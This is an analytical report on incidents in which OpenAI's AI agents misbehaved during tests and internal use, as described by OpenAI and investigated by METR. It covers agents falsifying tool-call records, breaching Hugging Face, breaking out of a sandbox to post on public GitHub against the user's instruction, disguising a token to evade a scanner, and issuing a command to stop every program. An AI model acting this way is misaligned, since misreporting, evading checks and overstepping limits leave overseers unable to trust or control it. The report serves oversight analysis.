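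In the reasoning next to that entry, the agent wrote that the falsification had worked. So in these transcripts, the record of actions was sometimes false while the model's own account of them was accurate, the opposite of what the evidence on self-reports would suggest. The agents appeared unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces. If so, this is some evidence that avoiding such training keeps traces informative.

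The false entries are also a reason to keep a record outside the agent's environment. The agents had to take visible steps before they could falsify a result, but after that the transcript was no longer reliable evidence of which commands had run. METR found no agent that had edited earlier entries, but acknowledges that it might have missed more skilful tampering.

By contrast, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs, because OpenAI was discussing the models' training, while METR examined transcripts from the July test. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

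### Would a monitor have stopped it?

The reasoning traces existed throughout the attack, but OpenAI's monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than research tests. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. It says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about cheating. But it is the company's own claim about a system it revised after learning what to look for, and the report doesn't give a false alarm rate. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve them.

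The claim also doesn't show how much the reasoning would have helped, because the system reads tool calls as well. OpenAI separately tested auto-review, its reviewer agent for risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. Reviewing tool calls might therefore have been enough to expose the attack, even if it revealed less about the motive.

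Either kind of alert could have had the same outcome as the one on 27 June. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this problem more directly than better detection would. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

### A model that posted to public GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes smaller incidents involving another internal model, which OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods. The table shows what permissions, logs and reasoning traces contributed in three of them, according to OpenAI's account.

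| | Posting to GitHub | Seeking private solutions | Stopping programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Published its results, although its instructions allowed only Slack | Tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem | Issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop |
| Access | A sandbox that was meant to block outside access | An authentication token, whose origin and scope the account doesn't give | A command shell on a shared computing system |
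| Check that failed | The sandbox | A scanner blocked the token at first, then missed it in disguised form | A new monitor did not catch the command, which timed out before it ran |
| Record that revealed it | Not stated | Not stated | A replay of earlier work, which OpenAI ran to test the monitor |
| What the trace added | Not stated | The model's intention to get around the scanner | Not stated |

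In the GitHub case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit their results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked by the sandbox, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then submitted its results. The model followed the contest's ordinary instructions over its user's. Nobody had planted a hostile instruction, so a filter that searched for attacks would probably have found nothing.

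OpenAI says it closed the submission quickly but doesn't say how quickly, or what alerted it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's work, and one of them came from another company's agent. The damage here was slight, but if the model had posted a customer list, deleting the post wouldn't have helped once a stranger had copied it. OpenAI also doesn't say which GitHub credential the model used, so we can't tell whether a narrower one would have prevented the post.

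OpenAI describes the model's reasoning in only the second of the three incidents. The reasoning trace showed that the model was trying to get around the scanner, but so did its comments to the user, so a person who read only those comments would have learned of the plan. Although agents' reports have high rates of omission, an incomplete report can still disclose the important violation.

The third incident is the closest to what an ordinary business might suffer. Many of the model's commands had become stuck, and it tried to clear them by stopping everything. OpenAI classed this as low severity, but on a machine that also ran the shop's order database, the command could have taken the shop offline if it had succeeded. The July tests did cause an outage, when the agents sent so many requests that OpenAI's package service became unavailable. If the model were allowed to stop only its own programs,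 a command to stop everything would do less harm, whatever the model's reason for issuing it.

The command came to light only after OpenAI had changed its safeguards. After incidents like the first two, OpenAI suspended the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed, including this command, to be minor. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

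### What the incidents share, and which ones are missing

Each of these agents was working on a task its operator had set, and no outsider had hijacked it. Each met an obstacle, such as an impossible problem, a blocked connection or a stuck command. In several cases a check refused the direct route, and the agent kept looking until it found another. A refusal should therefore alert someone as well as block the request, because repeated refusals were often the earliest sign of trouble.

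The published traces were mostly useful afterwards, for explaining what had happened. In the Hugging Face attack, security alerts and another company's evidence led OpenAI to its agents, and the agents' reasoning then provided much of the explanation. The reasoning came second because of where OpenAI had placed its monitors, so the incident is weak evidence about how well traces could work as an early warning.

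All of the incidents come from one developer's tests and internal use. The agents were unusually persistent, had broad tools, and sometimes ran with safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments repeating the July test with its production harness and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A refund agent with three narrow tools has far fewer ways to cause harm, and its owner would probably have no raw reasoning to examine afterwards.

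The public knows only about incidents that somebody discovered and chose to disclose. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had taken less, or attacked a company with poorer records, the link might never have been found. OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, and the agreed questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR says it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. It has called for independent investigations that also trace the causes of such incidents in training, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

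This selection probably distorts the comparison between controls. When a permission check stops an agent completely, there is usually no incident to report, so a collection of incidents makes permissions look weaker than they are. The selection favours reasoning traces, because investigators can find and explain misbehaviour most easily when the agent has written about it plainly. An agent that did harm without writing down its reasons is less likely to appear in a report.
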